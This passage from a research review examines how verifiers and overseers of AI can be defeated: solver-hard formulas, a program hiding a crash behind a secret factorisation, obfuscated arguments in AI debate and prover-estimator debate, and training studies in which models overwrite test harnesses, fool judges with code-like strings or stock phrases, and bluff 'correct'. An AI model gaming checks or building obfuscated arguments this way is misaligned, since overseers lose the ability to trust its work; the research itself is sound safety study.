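| Pessiland: hard cases are easy to generate, but not with their solutions | Yes | No |
| Minicrypt: one-way functions exist | Yes | Yes |

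A fifth world, Cryptomania, adds public-key encryption to Minicrypt.

In Heuristica, Grouse might need a week to find a problem that would take Gauss more than a day, and a year to find one that would take him more than a month. Impagliazzo's first reaction is that this world is as good as one where NP is easy, because real life presumably won't "solve intractable problems just to give us a hard time". But an optimizer with a large budget and a reward for defeating the verifier might do roughly that. Gutfreund and colleagues' theorem is compatible with Heuristica, since their generator runs longer than the solver it defeats.

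Impagliazzo then gives two reasons to doubt his own reassurance, neither of which involves malice. One is that difficulty can accumulate if the time to solve a problem depends on the time someone spent thinking it up. Suppose every problem takes twice as long to solve as it took to think up, and its solution leads to the next problem. If the first takes an hour to think up, it takes two hours to solve. The second then took three hours to think up, counting the work on the first, so it takes six to solve. The third takes 18 hours, and the tenth takes over four years. A submitter that builds each artifact on the results of earlier ones could similarly produce work that is increasingly hard to check, without trying to.

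The other reason concerns circuit design. An engineer who wants the smallest circuit for some function needs a way to check that a candidate really computes it. In Heuristica, a checking algorithm works on most circuits. But finding the smallest ones seems to take an exponential amount of search, so they could be exactly the rare inputs on which the algorithm fails. The same worry applies to any optimizer that uses a lot of computation to find fast code or compact designs.

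Most cryptographers assume that one-way functions exist, which would put the real world in Minicrypt or Cryptomania. If they are right, someone who sets out to make hard inputs can do so with little effort. Practical questions remain, such as how much effort a submitter without any insight would need.

### Searching for slow formulas

In *Hard Instances on Demand*, Fravel, Koutecký and Tsitsei (2026) tested how well an optimization program could find problems that take a solver a long time. They represented each problem as a list of numbers, which the program chose, and gave the program the solver's running time as the score to maximize. The program received no code and no theory about what makes problems hard.

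For SAT, each formula had 200 variables and 1,000 clauses. Every clause is an "or" of three variables or negated variables, so the optimizer had 3,000 entries to choose. In a second version, it could also choose how many clauses to use. A formula may be too hard for one solver and trivial for another, so Fravel and colleagues scored each formula by the fastest of three solvers with different strengths. MiniSat is a standard CDCL solver, CryptoMiniSat can reason about parity, and the third combined the solver CaDiCaL with a program that exploits symmetry.

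The team first tried up to 256 optimization methods in short runs of 15,000 formulas each. The best ones then got five runs of 100,000 formulas. Timings on the shared computers were unreliable, so the team measured the winners again on a single machine. Times in the table are in seconds. The last column is for march, a solver of a different design that wasn't part of the score.

| Formula | Fastest of the three targeted solvers | march |
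|---|---|---|
| Typical random formula from the search space | about 0.01 | not reported |
| Hardest from random search with an equal number of tries | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| One random formula at the ratio where random formulas are hardest | 0.94 | 0.12 |
| Evolved, with an adjustable number of clauses | 11.1 | 0.42 |
| Evolved, with 1,000 clauses | 12.0 | 0.63 |
| Pigeonhole formula, 12 pigeons and 11 holes | 0.009 | 59.6 |
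| Van der Waerden formula | over 60 | over 60 |

The best evolved formula took about 26 times as long as the hardest one that random search found, and over 1,000 times as long as a typical one. When the optimizer could vary the number of clauses, it ended with 889, or about 4.4 per variable. Random formulas with three entries per clause are known to be hardest near 4.27. However, that ratio explains only part of the difficulty, since the random formula measured there was far easier than either evolved one.

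The difficulty was specific to the kind of solver the search targeted. Kissat, another CDCL solver that wasn't used in the score, took 9.2 seconds on the hardest evolved formula, but march took only 0.63. Fravel and colleagues then ran a new search against four solvers, including march and kissat. The best formula took 1.36 seconds on the fastest of them, over 130 times as long as a typical formula. Adding march, a solver of a different design, therefore made the search much less effective but didn't stop it from finding a hard formula.

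To compare these with human efforts, they took the 498 formulas of at most this size from the archive of the SAT Competition, an annual contest between solvers. Of these, 387, or 78%, were easier than the weaker evolved formula. The other 111 all belong to seven families that people built or generated by a special recipe, many of them to hide a contradiction about counting or parity. No formula from a practical application was nearly as hard. So a blind search can find harder formulas than most of those people have collected, but someone who understands the solver's method can make even harder ones without any search. The van der Waerden formula, which encodes a theorem about coloring the numbers from 1 to 160, is another example, though it is larger than the others. A formula designed this way can still be easy for a solver that uses a different method, as the one targeted solver that exploits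 symmetry settles the pigeonhole formula in a hundredth of a second.

The results on other problems were mixed. In one kind of factory scheduling, the team found a problem that took the commercial solver CP Optimizer 238.6 seconds, compared with 4.5 for the hardest of 100,000 random ones. A rival solver, CP-SAT, couldn't prove the best schedule optimal within 600 seconds, although the search had never used it. But a smaller scheduling problem that took CP-SAT 18.2 seconds took CP Optimizer only 0.33. For finding a closed tour through a network, the gain over random search was only about twofold to threefold. Some of the difficulty also depended on the solver's random choices. One evolved traveling salesperson problem took about 10 seconds with the random seeds used in the search but 1.3 seconds with new ones. A verifier that uses new random seeds for every submission would therefore be somewhat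 harder to attack this way.

A submitter would also need the running time of every attempt. If the verifier reported only "unknown" at a time limit, the optimizer would get no guidance until it had already caused a timeout. Twelve seconds is also well below the 15 minutes that SV-COMP allows. Searching for harder formulas takes longer, because each attempt runs the solver. At 15 minutes an attempt, one run of 100,000 attempts could use 25,000 hours of processor time, though difficulty in the scheduling problems also grew steeply with size. Fravel and colleagues estimate that their recommended procedure takes a few hundred to a few thousand processor-hours per problem, and they leave open whether it stays practical at larger sizes. A submitter would need to do the search only once, since the same slow formula can go into any number of programs.

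### Hiding a known flaw in a hard case

None of the formulas in Fravel and colleagues' table of per-solver times has a solution, so a program that crashes only when one of them is true never crashes. Such a program wastes the verifier's time, but it has no flaw, and accepting it would do no harm. To get a flawed program accepted, a submitter needs a formula with a solution that the verifier can't find. To exploit the flaw later, the submitter also has to know the solution.

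If one-way functions exist, a submitter can easily pose a problem that is hard for the verifier while knowing the answer. Suppose a submitter secretly chooses two 300-digit primes, multiplies them and puts the product $N$ into a short program that reads two numbers and crashes if both are greater than 1 and their product is $N$. The submitter knows two inputs that trigger the crash, but a verifier that searches for the crash has to factor $N$, which nobody knows how to do in a reasonable time for well-chosen primes of this size. This would be impossible in Pessiland, a hypothetical world without one-way functions, because the submitter could pose hard problems but would never know their answers.

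When the generator built by Gutfreund and colleagues outputs a formula, nobody may be able to tell whether the solver's answer to it was wrong. They asked whether anyone could obtain formulas with known solutions from the weaker assumption that NP is hard in the worst case. They called such a procedure a "dream-breaker" because it would let anyone refute a claim to have solved SAT. Vereshchagin reports that later work constructed a dream-breaker. For every fast solver, it produces a formula together with its solution, and for infinitely many lengths the solver will probably miss the solution. Like the original generator, it depends on the solver.

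How much this helps the submitter depends on what the verifier does when it finds nothing. A sound verifier returns "unknown" for the factoring program, so a gate that rejects unknowns or requires a certificate keeps it out. But a test suite accepts the program, because its tests have practically no chance of including the two primes. A human reviewer might notice the suspicious comparison with $N$, though an author could make it less conspicuous. In general, a well-hidden flaw leads to a false accept whenever the verifier treats not finding a flaw as evidence that there is none.

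### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can locate

AI safety researchers have met the same difficulty with *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two systems argue about an answer, and a person decides who is right. In the recursive version, one debater splits its claim into smaller claims, and the opponent picks one to dispute. The debater then splits that claim, and this repeats until the judge can check what remains. The judge checks one step of an argument that might contain millions. This works if an opponent who knows the conclusion is wrong can also find the wrong step.

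In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report experiments, with people as debaters and judges, in which a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. In these cases both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong but neither knows where the mistake is, so the dishonest debater doesn't need a secret like the two primes.

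Their example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes that RSA Laboratories published as a factoring challenge. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime, and mathematicians can prove the test reliable. A dishonest debater who claims that the number is prime can split the claim in two, saying that no prime factor lies below some number $X$ and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but an opponent who could always tell which one is false could factor the number. If the dishonest debater keeps splitting until there are a million intervals, at most two contain a prime factor, so an opponent who disputes one at random has at most a two-in-a-million chance of exposing the lie.

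An honest argument looks much the same to the judge. One debater says that every step is probably right, and the other says that there must be a mistake somewhere but can't point to it. Any step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, and so is almost any step in the dishonest one. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular example would be a problem in a real debate, because the honest debater could explain why factoring is much harder than following a proof about a primality test.

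Barnes and Christiano had no such remedy for the physics questions in their experiments, such as one about icebergs and one about a train on a circular track. They describe how a dishonest debater can build these arguments. The debater chooses a smaller claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The claim must sound like something an honest debater would say, and it must support the answer if the judge accepts it. The debater then argues for the smaller claim in the same way, and repeats the process. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected many false assumptions, which make it easy to defend a false conclusion. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this worked for every physics question they were studying.

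A judge who distrusts every long argument in which each step has to hold would also distrust honest arguments of that form. Barnes and Christiano found that they sometimes needed a judge who was at least 99% confident about each small step, which they considered unreasonable. If an argument has 100 independent steps and the judge is 99% sure of each, the chance that all of them hold is about 37%. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate might verify arguments too long for an unaided person to check, but probably not arguments that are long relative to the computation used in training.

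One proposed defence makes the dishonest debater solve a similar problem whose answer the opponent already knows. In the factoring version described in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, the opponent multiplies two primes of its own and asks a fresh copy of the dishonest debater whether the product has a factor in a certain interval. If the copy says no when the opponent knows there is one, the opponent can prove that answer false. If the copy says it doesn't know, this suggests the debater had no basis for its claims about the original number.

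The defence requires hard problems with known solutions, so it fails for some of the problems that would make Pessiland unpleasant. The post illustrates this with a cryptographic hash function, which turns any string into an unpredictable value. If the question asks for a string that hashes to a value fixed in advance, the opponent can't generate a solved example without doing the hard search. But if the value is part of the question, the opponent can pick a string, compute its hash and ask for a string with that hash. In the comments, a reader objects that the dishonest debater's copy could always answer "I don't know". The reply concedes that this answer would count as evidence only if the two problems are similarly difficult, and that nobody had found a useful way to formalize this.

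### Asking the opponent for probabilities

*Prover-estimator debate* changes what the opponent has to do. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, no longer ask the opponent to find the faulty step. The prover, Alice, makes the argument, and the estimator, Bob, only states how likely each part is to be true. Each round goes as follows:

1. Alice splits the current claim into smaller claims.
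2. Bob assigns a probability to each, which may assume that the earlier ones in the list are true.
3. Alice picks one of them and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or right.
4. The judge decides whether Bob's new probabilities are consistent with the one he gave the larger claim.
5. The claim that Alice picked becomes the current claim.

In the last round, the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true. Alice gains if Bob's errors lie in the direction she named and loses if they lie in the other direction. Bob's reward is the opposite of hers. The possible reward grows by a factor of $r > 2$ each round, so each round outweighs all the earlier ones combined.

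Consider again a number $N$ that is the product of two different primes. The smaller prime must lie below $\sqrt{N}$. Suppose Alice claims that $N$ has no prime factor there, and splits the range into four intervals. Bob knows that the claim is false but has no idea which interval contains the factor. He can give these probabilities that an interval has no factor, each on the assumption that the earlier intervals have none:

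$$\tfrac34,\quad \tfrac23,\quad \tfrac12,\quad 0$$

Bob's probabilities multiply to 0, which is consistent with his view that the whole claim is false. To win, Alice has to point to a probability that is too high or too low, but she can't factor $N$ either, so she has no basis for choosing one and her expected reward is close to zero. With a million intervals, Bob's probabilities would be almost 1 for most of the list and would still multiply to 0. In the original debate, he would have had to guess the right interval.

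Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that gives her almost nothing on average for false claims and needs computation comparable to hers. They construct it by repeatedly playing Alice against herself and adjusting Bob's probabilities after each round until she can't tell them apart from the truth. The construction requires knowing Alice's strategy, so the guarantee applies to a Bob who responds to a fixed Alice.

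An honest Alice also needs her argument to be *stable*, meaning that it doesn't depend on arbitrarily small changes in the probabilities of its parts. Suppose she gives a correct proof with 100 steps, all of which must hold. If Bob puts each step at 95%, he is off by only 5 percentage points on each, but the product is 0.6%, so he can consistently claim that her conclusion is almost certainly false. Alice can't catch him in a large error because he hasn't made one. In a stable argument, 90% confidence in each part might lead to 95% confidence in the whole, so a dishonest Bob has to make a substantial error somewhere. *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), states that the factor $r$ must also be at least $1/\epsilon$ if the argument tolerates errors of size $\epsilon$.

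The condition affects usefulness more than safety. Alice may fail to win with a correct argument if it is unstable, but a dishonest argument gains nothing from being unstable. In this respect the protocol works like a gate that rejects unknowns, so it can reject correct arguments that are unstable.

Alice can make an argument stable if she has enough independent evidence. With three independent pieces that are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right 97.2% of the time, and more pieces raise that further. John von Neumann used the same idea to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. But the protocol doesn't check that the evidence is independent. If all three pieces repeat the same mistaken source, the majority is no better than one of them, and an argument that relies on the vote can then be wrong without anyone noticing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that using the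 method this way is safe only if the evidence is independent.

A follow-up, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), strengthens the guarantee for honest debaters. In its protocol, honesty is each player's best policy on every individual question, whatever the opponent does. However, the protocol requires many human judgments. The paper also proves that any protocol that can only ask people for judgments, and uses no information about how they reach them, may need a number of questions that grows exponentially with the depth of the argument to find a flawed step. The paper's protocol matches that lower bound, so one that needs fewer judgments would have to relax the assumption.

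### The dispute over how often such arguments arise

Prover-estimator debate removes the reward for making an obfuscated argument, but an honest debater still needs a stable argument to win. Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Beth Barnes praised the technical work but said it shouldn't change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She found the paper's title somewhat misleading and said the protocol doesn't solve the examples in her original post. Her concern had always been telling certain honest arguments from dishonest ones. A judge can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but then the judge also ignores the honest ones among them.

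Jacob Pfau disagreed about how much the result should change people's views. He thought that most people who knew of the problem hadn't realized it could be confined to honest debaters losing, so the result should matter to them. He also asked whether Barnes's real objection was that Bob's strategy, though it takes comparatively little computation in theory, might still take too much in practice.

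Barnes sees two reasons for hope. First, obfuscated arguments might be rare. She thinks it quite possible that her recipe for constructing them wouldn't work for arbitrary claims, given fairly weak assumptions about what the debaters know. The honest debaters in her experiments may also have used poor tactics, since they could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. A commenter on the earlier post similarly suggests that a model that learned to translate a language only from text in that language might struggle to invent a false translation without soon contradicting itself. Second, a protocol might be able to detect whether the debaters could find a mistake if there were one. They could find one in a proof about primality testing but not in a list of intervals.

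Thomas Kwa asked for an example of a claim without a stable argument. Barnes replied that the paper's definition seems to exclude any argument in which errors accumulate, including a proof that needs every step to be correct. That would exclude most mathematics in its usual form. Irving answered that the argument must also be compact and that Alice must know how to answer its smaller claims. Without that last condition, he said, one could rewrite a problem mathematically so that it always had plenty of independent evidence.

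Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes both have the same heuristics, for instance because they are copies of one model, and that Bob can see Alice's context or reasoning. If Alice is a much stronger or very different model, he expects she could make arguments Bob can't defend against. The factoring program creates the same situation, because its author knows the primes, and so would training a strong submitter against a weaker fixed checker.

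There is little evidence about how often models would produce such arguments. Barnes and Christiano's experiments used people, and Irving says that later experiments on debate and similar methods were too underpowered to detect the problem. He wants more tests with human participants and datasets designed to provoke it. Pfau suggested questions such as whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, where only the debaters can see the book. A dishonest debater could offer a different, entirely correct proof, and the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural. Pfau added that it is unclear what independent evidence would look like for such a question.

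## Does training push models into the verifier's weak spots?

Researchers have directly tested what happens to a model that trains against a checker for hundreds of steps, which experiments with human debaters can't show. They usually train the model on one verifier's reward and also score its work with a more reliable check that doesn't affect the training. If the reward keeps rising while the reliable score stalls or falls, the model has moved into one of the verifier's weak spots.

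### Early measurements

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They studied reward models, neural networks that developers of chat models were using to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Collecting human judgments throughout training would have been expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of a human judge. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on its judgments. Then they optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the 6-billion-parameter model's score, which they called the gold score.

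The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the starting one. The researchers fitted one formula for best-of-$n$ sampling, which keeps whichever of $n$ answers the proxy scores highest, and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

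Here $\alpha$ describes the early gains and $\beta$ describes how quickly the proxy's errors cancel them, with separate values for each method. Under best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at $d = \alpha/\beta$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, it peaks at $d = 5$ and loses the whole gain by $d = 10$. Larger proxies delayed the fall. A KL penalty during reinforcement learning worked much like stopping early, since it didn't raise the gold score available at a given divergence.

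These curves describe a graded score from a learned judge, so there is no reason to expect the same curve for a test suite that only passes or fails an answer.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models with a standard human-feedback pipeline. They then gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether each answer was correct, using questions about long passages and programming problems with known answers. Training made the answers more convincing but not more accurate. The raters' false-accept rate rose by 24.1% on the passages and 18.3% on the programs, although nobody had trained the models to mislead. The time limit probably contributed, because raters who run out of time still have to give a verdict, so a lack of time leads to false accepts instead of timeouts.

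### Lists in place of rules

Helff and colleagues studied the puzzle about eastbound trains, which a model can pass by listing the trains by name instead of finding the rule. They used 1,000 puzzles at four difficulty levels to compare models trained with RLVR and models trained without it. The table shows some of their results.

| Model | RLVR during training | Hardest 250 puzzles solved with a real rule | Lists in place of rules, all 1,000 puzzles |
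|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | presumed | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | presumed | 44% | 83 |
| GPT-5 nano | presumed | 3% | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | yes | 2% | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | yes | 2% | 0 |
| OLMo-3 7B | yes | 0% | 0 |
| Ministral-3 14B | no | 7% | 0 |
| GPT-4.5 | presumed not | 2% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | presumed not | 1% | 0 |

No model without RLVR produced a list. Lack of ability doesn't explain this, since writing a list takes no skill and GPT-4o wrote none even though it failed nearly all the hardest puzzles. But Helff and colleagues had to guess how OpenAI trained its models, and two of the three models known to have gone through RLVR produced no lists either. The two 32B models make a more informative comparison, because OLMo-3.1 had the same setup as OLMo-3 with more RLVR, and it produced 13 lists while OLMo-3 produced none.

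Using more computation when answering also led to more lists. GPT-5 mini produced none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high. Some lists from the larger GPT-5 looked like rules, such as one that classed a train as eastbound if it contained one particular car, or another, and so on for each eastbound train.

In a controlled experiment, the researchers also trained two copies of a 7B OLMo model for about 500 steps. One copy's verifier only checked the labels of the listed trains, and the other's renamed the trains first. With the label-checking verifier, reward and true performance rose together until about step 250. Reward then kept climbing while performance leveled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of a maximum reward of 10. With the renaming verifier, the gap stayed near zero. Only the verifier differed, so this is good evidence that the flawed check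 caused the lists, at least for one small model and one kind of puzzle.

### Judges that accept nonsense

A similar problem appeared during work on *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that places AI agents in a simulated smartphone with apps for email, calendar and contacts. Its verifier compares each action that changes something with an action that a human annotator wrote down. It requires exact matches for items such as an email's identifier and uses a language model to judge flexible text such as a message's content.

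When Froger and colleagues used an early version of this verifier as a reward, the agent learned to exploit the judge on search tasks, where the only action to check is the final answer. It put strings that looked like increasingly complex code into its messages to the user, and the judge couldn't handle them and accepted the messages. One message that was supposed to name the contact with the most calendar events consisted mostly of nested template commands and named nobody. Adding a general check on message style stopped the exploit. The team gives no success rate or comparison run, so the case shows that this can happen but not how readily. They also report that, in a sample of 450 hand-labeled runs, 99% of those their verifier accepted were correct. Those runs came from various models attempting the benchmark, so the figure doesn't measure resistance to an agent that trains against the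 verifier.

*Checking the Checkers* reports a run against a judge that stock openings could fool, in which 94.26% of the model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". In another experiment, 5 of 10 training runs on math problems collapsed, mostly to empty answers, which became dominant within about 170 steps.

Some models attack the checking program itself. When models could overwrite the test harness file, two of eight learned to do so. In a different experiment, Phi-4-mini overwrote the harness in 99.9% of its attempts and solved 1.2% of the programming problems. Early in training, it had tried to overwrite the harness and failed, then gone back to trying to solve the problems before it learned to overwrite the harness successfully. Models learned to overwrite the harness most readily when real solutions earned little reward.

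Exploits can also distort measurements of what models can do. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. In June 2026 it measured GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the runs in which the model cheated. Counting a cheating run as a success raises the estimate, and counting it as a failure lowers it. METR doesn't consider the measurements robust. The measurements also don't include a training comparison, so they can't show where the cheating came from.

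### Errors that training tolerates

Other experiments suggest that developers can train models well with a verifier that is often wrong. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, use a simple model of such errors. The verifier accepts a flawed answer with probability $\rho_0$ and rejects a correct one with probability $\rho_1$, whatever the answer contains. If $R^*$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a flawed one, the average reward is

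$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde R \mid R^*] = \rho_0 + (1-\rho_0-\rho_1)\,R^*$$

If a verifier rejects any correct answer 20% of the time and accepts any flawed answer 20% of the time, correct answers get an average reward of 0.8 and flawed ones 0.2. No kind of flawed answer gets a higher average reward than another. Correct answers still get more reward on average than flawed ones as long as the two error rates add up to less than 1. The difference here is 0.6, compared with 1 for a perfect verifier, so the model learns more slowly but in the right direction.

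Experiments broadly agree. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, using unit tests as the verifier. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and training strengthens those that score above the group's average. For some groups, chosen at random, the researchers swapped passes and failures. If each group is swapped with probability $p$, the average push on the model is $1-2p$ times its normal strength.

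Without noise, the model averaged 0.890 late in training on 90 held-out problems, up from 0.487 before training. At noise rates up to 20%, the average was within 1 point of that. The true loss could be larger, since the 95% interval at 20% noise runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better. The average was 2 points lower at 30% noise and dropped substantially at 40%.

The pattern of errors mattered even at the same error rate. The best score was 0.900 without noise, 0.891 with 10% of the groups inverted, 0.864 with 10% of the individual answers inverted, and 0.854 with 10% of the individual test results inverted. Errors in single answers or tests can change the ranking within a group, while group-wide noise either keeps the ranking or reverses it.

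*Checking the Checkers* describes an even more tolerant case. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on a math benchmark despite inverted rewards on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.85% without noise. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% inverted rewards, so tolerance varies a lot between models.

In all these experiments, the errors had nothing to do with what the model wrote. Plesner and colleagues redrew the noise each time a problem came up, and they state that this doesn't represent a verifier with lasting blind spots. They also used real models as judges to predict the test results. With a 30B judge, the trained model's best score was 0.871. With a 4B judge, its score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652 while the judge's reward kept rising. They ran each judge only once, and the judges differed in more than accuracy, but the 4B run looks like the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues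 described.

### Why an error the model can trigger is different

Suppose a verifier accepts any answer that contains a certain word, and 1% of a model's flawed answers contain it. A test before training will show a false-accept rate of 1%. But every flawed answer with the word earns the full reward, so training makes the word more common, and the false-accept rate can climb toward 100%. A verifier that accepts 20% of flawed answers at random will still accept 20% however the model changes, so it is safer to train against despite its higher measured error.

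Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by planting errors in a perfect verifier. They trained a 1.7B Qwen model and a 7B OLMo model for 500 steps to add and subtract long decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With the perfect verifier, both models improved from about 20% correct to about 90%.

Random verifier errors mostly delayed learning, but deliberately making the verifier accept certain wrong answers did more harm. When the verifier also accepted answers within a fixed percentage of the right one, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer by about step 50. Training compares the answers in a group, so once they all earned the same reward, the model had almost nothing left to learn from. Accuracy stopped rising before it reached its normal level.

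When a verifier accepted any answer containing a particular word, accuracy depended heavily on the word. *Checking the Checkers* reports accuracy of 85.6% with the perfect verifier, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", and 0.6% when it was "python". A model that starts with "Certainly!" can still do the arithmetic, but the models rewarded for "python" began to write Python-like code and make up its output.

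To predict such differences, Egashira and colleagues define the *conditional advantage* of a pattern $t$. They first compute how far each answer's true score lies above or below its group's average, in standard deviations, and call this $A^*$. Then they average it over the set $S_t$ of answers that contain the pattern:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

If two of four answers are correct, each correct one has $A^* = 1$ and each flawed one has $A^* = -1$. A pattern that appears only in the flawed answers has a conditional advantage of $-1$. The researchers repeated the training with many three-word patterns. Common patterns with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, and common ones with a positive value usually led to a plateau. Rare patterns with a negative value disappeared, because answers that contained them were usually wrong and the model was learning to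 avoid wrong answers.

Even removing errors can make the result worse. Egashira and colleagues took the verifier that accepted near misses and made it accept them only on one side of the right answer. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, but the trained models did worse, especially OLMo. They suspect that the one-sided range pushed the models to overestimate or underestimate systematically. (The section "What do statistics from human-written work predict?" covers audits that try to predict exploitation before training.)

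Planted triggers are probably easier to exploit than many natural flaws. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study of real unit tests that let some wrong programs through. During 800 training steps, these tests inflated the reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.20, and the share of false accepts didn't grow. In another study, researchers planted eight biases in a judge, and models exploited six of them after 68 to 478 steps.

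### When false rejections do more damage

The worst results so far come from false accepts, but false rejections can do more harm in ordinary training. Programs that compare a model's answer with an answer key mostly err by rejecting correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* cites an audit of 226,000 rejected math answers in which 38.5% were correct, usually in an unexpected format or notation. Repairing such rejections raised a trained model's score by 2.64 points, from 51.82 to 54.46. The faulty unit tests made a difference of only 0.20 points, although the two studies used different tasks. In a study by Cai and colleagues, training with uncorrected errors lowered a 3B Llama model's score on a general science test from 73.9 to 43.9.

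In a direct comparison in the survey, however, false accepts lowered accuracy more than false rejections did. Researchers kept the difference in average reward between correct and flawed answers at 0.3 and varied which error was more common. Accuracy was 14.6 when most errors were false accepts, 16.0 when most were false rejections, and 20.8 without errors. Plesner and colleagues also tried to vary the two rates separately, but their design can't show which error does more harm because they applied each error to the whole group, and swapping the two rates then leaves the training signal unchanged.

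Models can often avoid a false rejection by changing how they answer. In an extreme test, Egashira and colleagues made the verifier reject every answer written in English, so at first it rejected nearly all correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo got past the language detector by adding repetitive English words. Both then improved at arithmetic, but only after a long delay. If a verifier rejects every answer on some subject, however, the model can't avoid rejection by answering differently, and it learns nothing about that subject.

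Whether a verifier error is a false accept or a false rejection seems to matter less than whether the model's choices affect when it happens. Models learn to trigger false accepts and avoid false rejections when they can, while errors they can't influence mostly slow training.

### Paying for a claim that nobody can confirm

In all of these experiments the verifier reached a verdict. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies what happens when it can't. A model sees a Python function and says whether it is buggy or correct. If it answers "buggy", it must also give an input that makes the function fail, which is confirmed by running the function. No test can confirm "correct". The model earns $r$ for a working counterexample and $b$ for answering "correct", even if the function has a bug. In effect, the check on "correct" returns unknown, and the gate passes the answer with a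 reward of $b$.

Suppose the model's counterexamples work with probability $p$. On a buggy function, an honest attempt earns $pr$ on average, while a false "correct" always earns $b$. Honesty should therefore survive only if $pr/b > 1$. One of their coding models had $p = 0.735$, so a counterexample would have to pay at least 1.36 times as much as an unconfirmed "correct". The full condition is

$$\frac{\tilde p\, r}{b} > 1 + \kappa$$

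where $\tilde p$ is a weighted version of the success rate and $\kappa$ measures the pull of the functions that really are correct. On those, "correct" is the right answer, and learning to give it there makes the model more likely to give it everywhere. This pull weakens as the model settles on its answers to them.

Bottman and Oblomkov ran most of their experiments on logic puzzles that work the same way, because they could generate them freely and check every answer. They compared the normal reward with a lottery that rewarded honest answers at random, at a rate equal to the model's initial success rate. The two give equal rewards at the start, but the lottery doesn't give more as the model improves. At $pr/b = 0.95$, honesty fell in all four runs with the normal reward and then recovered to between 68% and 85%. It collapsed in all four lottery runs. Below the threshold, honesty survives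 only if the model's attempts improve before it stops making them.

No run above the threshold ended in a collapse of honesty in any of seven settings, which included logic puzzles, code, and math problems where the model could earn a reward for "I don't know". Rewarding honesty too heavily caused a different error. At $pr/b = 3$, two coding models labeled only 45% and 52% of the correct programs as correct. After honesty collapsed in one of the puzzle settings, a simple classifier fitted to the model's internal activations before training could still identify the right answer, which is why the researchers call the behavior bluffing.

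False rejections could also teach a model to make false claims. If the verifier rejected some valid counterexamples, honest attempts would succeed less often, and the same rewards could fall below the threshold.

The experiments rewarded unconfirmed claims by design, and the models had only 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. The results therefore show what a model can learn when a gate passes unconfirmed claims, but not how common such gates are. Bottman and Oblomkov point to a similar rule in practice, which gives partial credit for a well-formed counterexample even though the check has rejected it.

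### The cases sorted by weak spot

| Case | Reported by | Weak spot |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of train names | Helff and colleagues | Unmodeled: whether the rule applies to other trains |
| Code-like messages | Froger and colleagues | Unmodeled, close to unknown: the judge couldn't follow the message but accepted it |
| Empty answers and stock phrases | *Checking the Checkers* | Unmodeled: whether there is an answer at all |
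| Overwritten test harness | *Checking the Checkers* | Unmodeled: changes to the checker itself |
| Planted words and near misses | Egashira and colleagues | Unmodeled, by design |
| Smaller reward models | Gao and colleagues | Unmodeled: whatever the proxy failed to learn |
| Raters with a time limit | Wen and colleagues | Close to timeout, but the raters had to decide |
| Unconfirmed claims of correctness | Bottman and Oblomkov | Unknown, by design |
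| Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol | METR | Unmodeled: how the model reached a passing result |

Model judges and people don't fit these categories neatly. A solver that can't settle a formula returns unknown, but a judge limited to yes or no has to guess. A hard case can therefore lead directly to a false accept, as it would if a solver's unknowns were accepted. The overwritten harness is also unusual because that verifier didn't stay fixed.

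Timeouts and unknowns are rare in this record. *Checking the Checkers* tabulates 16 training results, and none involves either. The only clear unknown in the table comes from an experiment that deliberately rewarded that outcome. There are three possible explanations.

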